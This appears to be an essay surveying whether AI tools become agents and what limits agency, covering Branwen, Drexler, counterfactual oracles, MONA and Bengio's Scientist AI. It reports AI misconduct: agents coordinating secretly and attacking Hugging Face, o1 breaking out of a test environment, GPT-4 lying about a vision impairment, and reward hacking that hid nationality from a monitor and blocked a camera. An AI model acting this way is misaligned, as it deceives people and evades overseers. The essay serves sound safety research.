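In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of limited systems. In their example, one AI agent takes on a financial report, while three others respectively find news and company filings, extract the figures, and run the analysis. The first agent then combines the results, and together they do something none of them could do alone. The researchers expect such networks to develop because a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs and a leading model is expensive. They add that a network like this might arise without anyone noticing, and that people might be part of it, doing narrow tasks while the AI systems set the objectives.

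The hypothesis is mainly about ability, and a network can be very able without having a goal of its own. The four agents that write the report are pursuing the goal of whoever ordered it. If the work stops when that person cancels the order, nothing in the network was pursuing anything else. Tomašev and colleagues say, however, that AI agents could form group agents, as people do in companies, with aims that differ from their members' aims. A test for such aims would have to look for more than new abilities. Researchers could block an outcome that nobody had asked for and see whether the network found another way to reach it.

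The paper's main remedy is to make AI agents trade in controlled markets, cut off from the open internet and real finance, with rules that shape how they behave together. The random-bid experiments support the idea that much of a market's performance can come from its rules. They also suggest that designers should test every detail, given how much a single rule about old offers affected efficiency.

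In July 2026, OpenAI had tens of thousands of AI agents working independently on a very hard cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), they formed a hierarchy in which a leading agent assigned jobs, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the parts were already agents, the incident is closer to people founding a company than to cells forming a body.

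Bengio argues that reward-seeking leads agents to cooperate in this way whenever their goals overlap. The argument doesn't apply to tools, because a system without goals has nothing to gain by cooperating.

### What carries over to AI

A body or a swarm, like the shop's predictor and pricing program together, can pursue goals that none of its parts pursues. But we can't tell from these precedents how often this happens, because people cite the cases in which it did. Most collections of interacting parts, such as the auction, never became agents.

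One reason for caution is that life existed for roughly three billion years before animals appeared. AI developers work much faster because they supply capable parts and ways for those parts to communicate, but people then do much of the assembling. Companies also form quickly, but they are made of people, who are already agents.

Selection also requires wholes that differ from one another and pass on how their parts are arranged. An animal's egg carries the instructions for the entire body, including the mechanisms that suppress conflict among its cells. A network of AI services has nothing equivalent to an egg, and when a firm replaces one of the services, the same network continues with a new part and inherits no success from a parent. When firms copy a set-up that works, the process is closer to inheritance, but then people are choosing, as they do among AI products.

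Shared interests are the hardest to judge. Tomašev and colleagues note that many AI agents may be copies of one model, which should reduce conflict among them. The cells of a body share an interest because their genes reach the next generation when the body reproduces, whichever cells do the reproducing. Copies of a model, however, share an interest only if their goals come from their common weights. If the goals come from their instructions, two copies that negotiate for a buyer and a seller are opponents, like the traders in the auction.

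## Does every useful tool tend toward agency?

The auction and the swarm are single cases, so they can't show how often tools become agents. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on statistics and technology, made a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will prefer AI systems that act, and that these systems will also learn and reason better. If he is right, people who rely on tools, as Karnofsky hoped they would, will lose to rivals who use agents.

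"Want" in the title is a figure of speech, and the argument could support three different conclusions: that people will build agents, that agents will drive tools out of use, or that a given tool will itself turn into an agent. Each needs its own evidence, since agents could replace tools without any tool becoming an agent.

### The price of a human check

Branwen starts from what customers want. Drivers want directions only so they can reach their destination. Investors would rather have a profit than excellent advice on which stock to hold for a few microseconds. A system that only advises leaves the rest of the work to a person, who is slower.

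Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit that a slow human check puts on the speed of the whole process. If the check takes a share h of the time, and software does everything else s times faster, the process runs 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times as fast as before. However fast the software gets, this can't exceed 1/h. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision a trading program makes, so with the overseer in place the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

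Suppose a bank spends half an hour preparing the file for each loan application, and an officer spends another half hour checking the decision.

| Speed of preparing the file | Time with the check | Time without it | Gain from dropping the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As now | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 30.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes | 101 times faster |

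As long as the officer checks every file, better software soon stops helping, but the gain from removing her keeps growing. Branwen therefore expects firms to eventually replace the person, even with a system that is worse in other respects.

The limit applies to each application separately, so a bank can clear a backlog faster by hiring more officers. Hiring doesn't help a trading firm, because the opportunity passes before anyone can read about it. Other processes are slow for reasons unrelated to decisions. If a drug trial takes six years and a committee spends a week approving the plan, removing the committee shortens the process by about 0.3%.

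A check can be worth its cost. If the officer's half hour on each application costs $30 and she catches one bad loan in every 100 applications, the bank pays $3,000 for each bad loan it avoids, which is cheap if a bad loan loses $20,000. Branwen allows for such cases when he says that people will prefer agents unless they are "considerably worse".

But he doubts that checks stay useful as systems improve, because people who rely on a system lose the skill to correct it. His best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The professional testers who approved most of the planted dangerous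 commands are further evidence that a human check can do little good.

But every chess game soon ends in a result that shows whether the person helped. A bank may not learn for years which loans were bad, so it can be less sure that its officers add nothing. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, though he thinks the pressure will remain. He points to the US Air Force, which struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

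### Could many small services replace a general agent?

A customer may not need a general agent to get results. K. Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that perform tasks, rather than the usual picture of a single mind pursuing its own goals. One service might translate a contract and another check a bridge design, and each would stop when its task was done.

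The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already objected to this kind of plan in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Branwen quotes. He argued that a modern economy has such an enormous variety of tasks that many would change before programmers could write special software for all of them. Drexler answers that AI development is itself a set of tasks. If services can do the research, they can produce a new service whenever a new task appears. Rohin Shah, summarizing *Reframing Superintelligence*, says its core idea is to look at how AI progresses today, through research and development, and expect general intelligence to come out of that process.

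This would make a collection of services as versatile as an agent, but people would still have to supervise it. *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) compares the choice between services and agents to investing in companies. Its author buys shares in many firms, rewards them for raising long-run profits, and doesn't try hard to predict how much each will spend on research. This breaks the limits Drexler wants for AI services, but it saves the investor a lot of supervision. The author expects the same temptation with AI, and tentatively infers that people will put off the riskiest steps until systems are superhuman. Anthropic has already told a model to make a profit, though only with a small office shop at stake.

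Drexler's forecast also missed how developers would build services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, says the report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Instead, they trained a few large models on very broad data and adapted them to many tasks. Drexler's bounded services are still possible, because one model can translate contracts in one scaffold and check bridge designs in another. But the boundary is easier to remove, because an operator who wants an open-ended agent can run the model behind the translation service in a loop with tools instead of combining hundreds of specialists.

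### What counts as an action?

The economic argument would hold even if agents were no cleverer than tools. Branwen puts more weight on his other claim, that acting makes a system more intelligent. He uses "action" very broadly, for choices at five levels:

| Level | A choice the system could make | What the choice changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | Which parts of a photo to examine, and for how long | The current answer |
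| Training | Which examples to use next, and how far to adjust the weights | The model |
| Data | Which unlabelled photo to ask a person about | What the model learns from |
| Design | How many layers a network should have | The next model |
| Environment | Which move or experiment to try | The world outside |

He argues that a photo classifier does better if it can concentrate on the unclear parts of a picture, better again if it can ask for the kinds of photo it finds hard, and better still if it can search the web for them. Most of this is sound engineering. But choices inside a computation don't give a system a reason to want money, allies or its own survival. Every transformer, including one that has only ever predicted text, chooses which parts of its input to attend to. If attention counts as agency, then almost every useful system is already an agent, and we learn little about how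 dangerous a system is by calling it one.

A similar difficulty affects an older argument that capable systems must pursue goals. Imagine a system that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny each time to swap a fruit for one it prefers. A trader could keep offering it swaps until it had no money left. Decision theorists have proved that a system whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the average value of some score, called a utility function. Some people concluded that a system too clever to be exploited in this way must also pursue goals.

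Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed that coherent behaviour need not be goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. A weather model, for example, perfectly maximises a function that gives one point if it outputs exactly the forecasts it does output and zero otherwise. Karnofsky had made the same point about Google Maps in his critique of the Singularity Institute, writing that one could fit a utility function to any set of actions. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that consistency doesn't logically require goals.

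Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the arguments still imply a pressure in that direction, even if they don't make such behavior logically necessary. A system that does badly by its own standards has a reason to become more consistent, and as it does, it may pursue its aims more single-mindedly. This is plausible for a system that already cares about outcomes, but the weather model has no standards of its own, so the pressure doesn't apply to it.

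### What a system gains by choosing its data

The strongest support for Branwen's claim is a mathematical result at the data level. Suppose an engineer wants to find the load at which a type of cable snaps, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 kg. If she tests random loads, she needs on the order of 1,000 tests to find it to within a kilogram. If she starts at 500 kg, tries 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, she needs 10. To find it to within a gram, she would need about a million random tests, or 20 chosen ones.

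Branwen takes the general version from Burr Settles's 2010 survey of active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. On a simple problem like the cable, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). In a Bayesian setting, where the learner starts with probabilities for the possible answers, the number falls from d/ε to d × log(1/ε), where d measures the complexity of what is being learned.

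Branwen calls the simple case a toy problem. A single false reading would send the engineer to the wrong half of the range, so she would have to repeat each test if the tests were unreliable. More importantly, the result concerns only the number of labelled examples, so it matters most when labels are hard to get, as when every test destroys a cable. A language model in its first phase of training needs no separate labelling, because the next word is already in the text.

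The engineer's method is also a fixed rule that fits in a few lines of code and needs no learning. Bengio and colleagues similarly separate the predictor from the code that gathers information for it, in answer to the objection that a passive predictor would lose to systems that gather information and run experiments. In their proposal, ordinary code that people can audit decides when to search the web, query a database or run a simulation, and the predictor only receives the results. If developers train a component to make these choices, they must judge it by how much it improves the accuracy of predictions, never by its effects on the world.

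This is a good reply to the claim that the predictor itself has to become an agent. But the system as a whole still acts, and Bengio and colleagues leave its design for later work. They also warn that their argument no longer applies if developers train the predictor on the results of its own actions. Developers who follow their advice have to give up that training method, and Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how much ability would be lost.

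### Practice and prediction

Branwen's case for practice is harder to answer with a few lines of code. He imagines a large set of recordings of a robot arm moving at random. Gripping an object takes a long, exact sequence of movements, so the recordings probably contain no successful grip for a model to learn from. An agent can instead try its best guess, learn from the result and try something slightly better.

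Recordings of experts don't show how to recover from the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them. In Go, a "ladder" is a doomed chase across the board that good players seldom play out. Branwen notes that programs trained only on human games can have serious trouble when an opponent forces one on them. He cites work by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell on how quickly such errors can grow. Suppose a model copies an expert, slips at one step in 1,000, and gets every step after a slip wrong. It gets 0.05 steps wrong on average in a 10-step task and about 5 in a 100-step task, so a task 10 times as long produces 100 times as many errors. A model that had practised recovering would get about 0.1 steps wrong in the longer task.

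A model can still learn a lot from static data if the data contains some successes. The Decision Transformer learned from records of agents that moved at random and seldom succeeded, yet it could succeed more than nine times in ten when prompted for success. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that prediction from static data supplies most of the ability in modern AI. He writes that he is weaker than a champion strongwoman who can carry 300 kg, but would be stronger than her if he drove a forklift. That strength belongs to the whole system of driver and machine, and he suggests thinking of intelligence in the same way. A model trained on prediction adds to the intelligence of whatever uses it, whether a person or an AI agent.

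Barak estimates that 99.9% of the computation used to train a chat system like GPT-3.5 went into learning to predict text, and that a small amount of further training turned it into a chatbot. He thinks this is unavoidable because nobody could carry out 3.6 trillion training steps if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time. At one second per action, a single copy of the model would need about 114,000 years, but a million copies working at once would need about six weeks. The wait is therefore a serious obstacle when each action involves a patient or a building site, but a much smaller one when the action is writing a program that a computer can test. The share of computation spent on text prediction has probably fallen since 2023, because developers greatly expanded the later phases of training.

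Barak expects people to build agents and doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits, so he says he isn't arguing against Branwen's main position. He argues that tools and agents specialise, with a large predictor supplying most of the ability and a thin agent layer on top. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments that training on prediction does mostly produce intelligence without agency, but that people can very easily turn the result into an agent, as Auto-GPT had shown, and that competition pushes them to do so. The two agree on much of the mechanism but differ on how reassuring it is. Anyone can build an agent on top of the predictor, so Barak's account gives no reason to think agents won't be built. Sharing a predictor could also mean that many agents with competing aims have similar abilities, so that no one of them easily dominates.

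### The superset proof

Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to take no action except communicating, and it then behaves exactly like a tool, so having other actions available can't lower the best result it can achieve. The agent can do better than the tool when those actions help.

Branwen attaches two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and enough time afterward for the gains to outweigh the losses from experimenting. Suppose a help desk's tool answers 90% of questions correctly, and an agent could raise this to 92% by running its own tests on customers' computers. If the agent gives 50 extra wrong answers while it learns, the improvement makes up for them after another 2,500 questions. A help desk that gets only 1,000 questions before its product changes would do better with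 the tool.

The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers have limited budgets and can deploy neither. A system with more options is harder to train well, and Branwen concedes that agents are more difficult to build and may need far more computation. The comparison also counts only performance on the task, so two help-desk systems that give equally good answers would rank equally even if only one of them could delete a customer's files. Finally, "at least as good" allows for a tie, and Branwen accepts that a reader could believe the best tools and agents are equally intelligent.

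### Ten years of evidence

When Branwen wrote the essay, many of the most striking AI systems learned by acting. AlphaGo had started as a predictor of human moves, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Other programs had learned to play Atari games from the score. Branwen expected agents' advantage to grow as computers and datasets grew.

For several years, large-scale prediction did better than this suggested. GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) learned most of their abilities from a fixed body of text, without choosing their data or trying anything out. They could translate, answer exam questions and write programs, and no system trained on rewards alone came close to that breadth. Branwen later wrote that he had thought the danger of a tool's internal planning leading to agent-like behaviour was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3 imitated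 agents after training only on prediction.

A prediction about network design has also done poorly so far. Branwen quotes François Chollet, later a co-founder of ARC Prize, who suspected in 2019 that within ten years automated search would replace all the recent tricks for building and training neural networks. The transformer, which Google researchers designed in 2017, still underlies the leading language models, though Chollet's ten years don't end until 2029.

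The next phase fits Branwen's argument much better. Reinforcement learning contributed a lot to the rapid rise in agents' abilities that Reid and colleagues describe. The organisation METR estimates that GPT-4 could complete tasks a few minutes long, and that the leading models of early 2026 can complete tasks several hours long. Branwen had written that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. That matches the method developers arrived at, in which a model learns first from text and then from practice. He has revised the essay over the years, so it is hard to know how much of this he foresaw in 2016.

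Yudkowsky and Soares think that tools were bound to become agents, whatever developers wanted. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, they repeat the point that longer tasks demand more initiative. They cite OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and GPT-4, which needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA. When the person asked about this, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, having written in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot.

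These incidents show that a model can find its own subgoals, including dishonest ones, once people give it a task and a way to act. The GPT-4 example is more telling because that model got most of its ability from learning to predict. In both incidents, people were using the system for more than answers, so neither shows what would happen to a forecasting model or an oracle left in its original role.

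### Which conclusion follows?

Branwen's prediction that people would build agents has come true. The speed limit gave them a reason, and models trained on prediction gave them an easy starting point. The claim that agents will replace tools holds in only some kinds of work. It is most convincing where human checks take up much of the time and mistakes do little harm or show up quickly, as in trading and much of programming. Firms still use plain chatbots far more widely than agents. Agents also use tools heavily, since a coding agent runs compilers, search engines and test programs all day. As agents spread, some tools will therefore be used more, although fewer of their users will be people.

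The argument gives little reason to think that a given tool will become an agent. Amdahl's law gives a firm a reason to replace its tool, or to build software around it that acts on its answers, but neither step changes the tool itself. The superset proof compares two kinds of system and doesn't describe how one would become the other.

Branwen's closest example of a tool that became an agent is Google Maps, which is Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool. Branwen calls it a "secret agent". Millions of drivers follow its routes, their phones send back data on what happened, and Branwen assumes that Google constantly tests different versions on its users to increase usage. If so, the service as a whole tries different actions and keeps those that bring in traffic and advertising money, even though its designers set out to build a tool.

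The description fits Google and its software together better than it fits the route-finding program alone. Google's managers already wanted more users, and live tests help them get more, but the program might still look only for the quickest way to the airport. Branwen doesn't give an example of a route that Google's tests made worse, but anyone could look for one by comparing Google's routes with those of a second program that has the same traffic data. If Google's planner had learned to increase usage even when that made trips longer, it would sometimes list a slower road first, and the comparison would show how many minutes the driver had lost.

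## Which design choices could keep a predictor from becoming an agent?

Google's planner could learn to lengthen trips to increase usage only if Google chose between versions based on what drivers did after using them. To stop such goals from forming inside a model, a developer can try to design training so that no model is selected or rewarded for its influence on people. A developer can also limit what the whole system can do by restricting the software around a finished model, for example by giving it no tools or memory.

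### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An oracle that earns a reward for accurate published answers can gain from answers that make themselves true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed one that can't. They deliberately assumed the worst: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it does whatever earns the most reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, after which it could collect the maximum reward. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

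1. A user asks a question whose answer a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle outputs an answer without knowing whether anyone will see it.
3. Most of the time, the software gives the oracle a reward of zero, shuts it down, and only then shows the user the answer.
4. Occasionally, at random, the software hides the answer for good, waits for the real result, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

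If people will read an answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero before they see it, so nothing they do can raise its reward. It can earn a reward only for answers that stay hidden, so its best policy is to output the forecast that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. An accurate published forecast would have been 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Training reduced the error on hidden forecasts to zero, but the error on published ones stayed well above zero. The petrol newspaper had the same problem when it trained its model only on years without published forecasts.

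A warning should predict what would happen if nobody acted on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published warnings would get more reward if the accidents happened.

The design suits a narrow range of questions. To learn whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. The user also can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle's best forecast would then account for people reading the second oracle's answer. And the oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the software hides 1% of them, 1,000 training examples take 100,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* sketches a variant in which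 answers are hidden only in the world model that the system uses for planning.

These design choices remove a reward for influencing readers, but they don't rule out a learned optimiser whose own objective differs from the training reward. They also depend on an automatic checker that the oracle can't tamper with.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers reward many systems for finishing multi-step tasks, and reinforcement learning then gives early steps credit for later rewards. If an early step makes later rewards easier to collect dishonestly, training makes the system more likely to repeat that step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose not passing that credit back, a method they call MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval").

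Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the total reward for that step and all later ones, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …. MONA uses only r₁ + a₁, where a₁ is an overseer's score for how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, given without seeing how it turns out. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

The Google DeepMind researchers compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same reward signals. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests, even if they covered the problem poorly, and another if its program passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made the program trivial. Its measured reward was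 high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

In the second setting, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone. It wrote that a Welsh applicant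 with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an English applicant with the same figures was left with "very little disposable income". The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it got roughly the best score possible without that information.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the game when a box went in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. An agent that looked one step ahead, guided by the overseer's approval, did not do this. Planning further ahead generally made agents better at the task and more likely to block the camera.

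The method stops working if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the rater in the loan task with a frozen copy of the model, which finished the job and reported the outcome, the tone of the summaries began to encode applicants' nationality again. The same problem can arise even if the overseer only predicts outcomes. If traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden signal, they would correctly forecast a high score, and rewarding the model based on that forecast would reinforce the signal.

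MONA also does not prevent tricks that take one step, such as flattering a user in a single reply or writing a program that returns the answers a test expects. The paper proves that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves the current step. Nothing in the method prevents a model from carrying out a longer trick that training never rewarded but that fits a character it learned from text.

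MONA can also rule out good actions that an overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, for which they would first improve monitoring. But they warn against using a weak monitor as a training signal, which they compare to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. The loan model illustrates this risk, though in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the model still hid it. They suspect it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

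### Scientist AI: recording who said what

Counterfactual oracles and MONA both keep a reward and change when it applies. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, wants to train a predictor with no reward from the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed this "Scientist AI" to help human scientists, check actions that AI agents propose, and help build more capable AI safely. The 2026 paper on honest prediction, by Bengio and colleagues, gives a mathematical version of the central part of the proposal.

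A language model learns to continue the swindler's letter to Mrs Hale in the swindler's voice. As a first step, Bengio and colleagues would instead convert the letter into a record that somebody wrote those words to her on a certain date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements would enter the data as facts. Their example is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. A record that the Society made this claim is accurate even though the claim is false.

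The trained model, called the Predictor, estimates the probability that one statement is true given others. Whenever somebody has claimed something, training also has to estimate whether the claim is true, since its truth is one possible reason for making it. Suppose 5% of cold remedies work, and sellers claim success for all of those and for 90% of the rest. A seller's claim then raises the probability that a remedy works from 5% to only 5.5%. If a trial also finds an improvement, as trials do for 80% of remedies that work and 5% of those that don't, the probability rises to 48%. A model that imitated sellers would instead write that the remedy works.

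This approach requires the Predictor to treat "the remedy works" as a statement about the remedy, even though nearly all its data consist of things people have said about remedies. Bengio and colleagues expect training to produce this reading because explaining the claims of many sellers, doctors and patients with one fact is more compact than explaining each claim separately. They present this as an assumption and suggest ways to test it, such as comparing the Predictor's answers to "x is true" and "somebody said x" across paraphrases and languages.

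### Training that ignores consequences

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed training an oracle on a static dataset and letting training change only its parameters, so that it would gain nothing from making the world more predictable.

The 2026 paper makes this a formal requirement called consequence-invariant training. The dataset is fixed before training starts. Nothing that happens after deployment can reward the model, and developers can't choose between saved versions by how well they did in use. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings would break the rule, and so would A/B testing. Results observed after deployment may be added to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

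Adding later results to the data resembles the newspaper's yearly retraining, which didn't reward steering but could still settle on a forecast that was accurate only because people read it. To deal with this, Bengio and colleagues treat each published forecast as an event with its own effects. The Predictor must answer questions such as "What is the chance of a bank run if we publish a forecast of 90%?" In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published, and the Predictor would report all three. Separate code would then choose among them by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. If no forecast would be accurate once published, the code could release the one that comes closest.

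They also state the requirement mathematically. If two possible futures share the same past and were equally likely beforehand, training should treat a predictor exactly as it treats the counterpart made by swapping those futures. Their example is a marker that starts at zero on a number line and steps right with whatever probability the predictor publishes, as long as that is between a quarter and three quarters. All such forecasts come true, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. But left and right are mirror images, so a predictor with the required symmetry that publishes 70% at position 3 must publish 30% at position −3, which means it can't push the marker toward 5 from both positions.

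It could push the marker toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has. They prove that the ideal predictor, which training aims at, has the symmetry, but it is difficult to test from the outside whether a real training process respects that symmetry.

### A guardrail with a written rule

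The Predictor outputs only probabilities. A scaffold made of ordinary code controls which questions it receives and which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) reaches a threshold.

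Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 if the scaffold withholds an answer and 3 in 10,000 if it releases it. The log-odds rise by about 1.1, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. The rule measures the relative increase, so it would also block an answer that raised the risk from 1 in a billion to 3 in a billion. It assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding is risky need separate analysis.

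This guardrail is designed to act on consequences, but people can read its rule, unlike a learned goal. Someone still has to specify the harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand heavy optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", and they settle for an imperfect one.

Small risks may also add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1, all would stay below a threshold of 0.5, but together they could raise the log-odds by 10, multiplying the odds of harm by about 22,000. Even for a perfectly honest Predictor, Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that this guardrail would keep the total risk within limits. They say anyone who deploys the system must check this assumption for the harm in question.

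### The safety theorem

With unlimited computation, the Predictor would reach the ideal probabilities, and under that last assumption the system would be safe. Real training stops early, and the theorem covers the imperfect predictors it may produce along the way. A predictor counts as dangerous if, running behind its guardrail for the whole deployment, it raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem is

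P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

All the predictors that random starting weights could produce can be sorted into bands, so that those in the same band have almost the same training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises a band's share of dangerous predictors, across all bands and steps.

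Suppose, for illustration, that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and that training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common. Then the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

A trained predictor must fall into some band, and within each band the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the overall chance can't be higher. It is harder to show that the two terms are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. If C_bad were a billion in the example, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

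They expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many mistakes in the same direction. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and its guardrail would have to miss perhaps 100 warning signs for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

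A network's errors often have a common cause. A single flaw, such as rating any message in a therapist's tone as safe, could produce all 10,000 mistakes. An appendix to the paper uses geometry to estimate how rare dangerous predictors are. In a space with one dimension for each possible question, a random set of errors is very unlikely to concentrate on the few questions that matter for one harm. But the appendix notes that this estimate can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where the training error hardly changes, since many predictors would then share them.

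The argument about C_bad is that training contains no signal pointing toward harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Unlike the strict counting argument for schemers, this one puts training's bias toward some predictors into a separate term, though Bengio and colleagues have no estimate of that term. Researchers could test a claim that R_shell is small by looking for dangerous predictors in bands where training tends to end up. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

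### Objections to the Scientist AI

A learned optimiser might form inside the Predictor even though nothing rewards it. Bengio and colleagues reply that it could cause harm only through many coordinated errors, and that the theorem already counts a predictor that makes such errors as dangerous, whatever produced them. Training must also give real weight to the kinds of questions the guardrail will ask, so that errors on those questions raise the training error. The reply is consistent, but its strength depends on the evidence that the two terms are small.

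Another objection is that a model may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting it eliciting latent knowledge. To address this, the design includes a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might bear on a question. The Predictor assigns each a probability, and these feed into the final answer. If the stated reasons don't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent and training will penalise them. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because a network could hold information that never appears in the statements. They argue that hidden information would become dangerous only by causing coordinated errors, so their answer depends again on the theorem.

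The paper doesn't cover people who use an honest Predictor to do harm, or honest mistakes that result from too little data. It doesn't establish whether an agent built on top of the Predictor would be safe, or whether the guarantees hold when several Predictors interact. It sets requirements for converting text into records of who said what, but doesn't supply a finished method. It also assumes that nobody chose the data to push the Predictor toward a particular outcome.

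Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. As of their July 2026 paper, LawZero's proposal was a specification with proofs about some of its parts, and the most useful evidence would come from building the system it describes. The specification calls for training the Predictor from scratch on the converted data. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a cheaper trial that starts from an existing language model and continues training it with the new data and objective. This trial could show whether the approach makes models reason more accurately or behave more safely than ordinary training does, though it wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions.

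### Restrictions on the surrounding system

A developer doesn't have to settle what a model might be aiming at before limiting what it can do. Each of the usual restrictions closes one route and leaves others open:

| Restriction | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory between calls | The model can't build on its own earlier outputs | People or a scaffold can put the record back into the input |
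| No ability to act | The model can't change files, send messages or spend money | People can carry out the answers |
| A fixed list of answers | The model can't choose persuasive or misleading words | The choice of answer can still change the outcome |
| Limits on search | Software can't draw thousands of outputs to find an extreme one | The model can still plan within one answer |

In the Scientist AI, the Predictor's output may depend only on the current question, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many calls. But outputs from separate calls can still be coordinated without memory, because the same weights respond to the same cues each time. For example, a mental-health guardrail that is more likely to approve text written in a therapist's tone would make the same mistake with every user.

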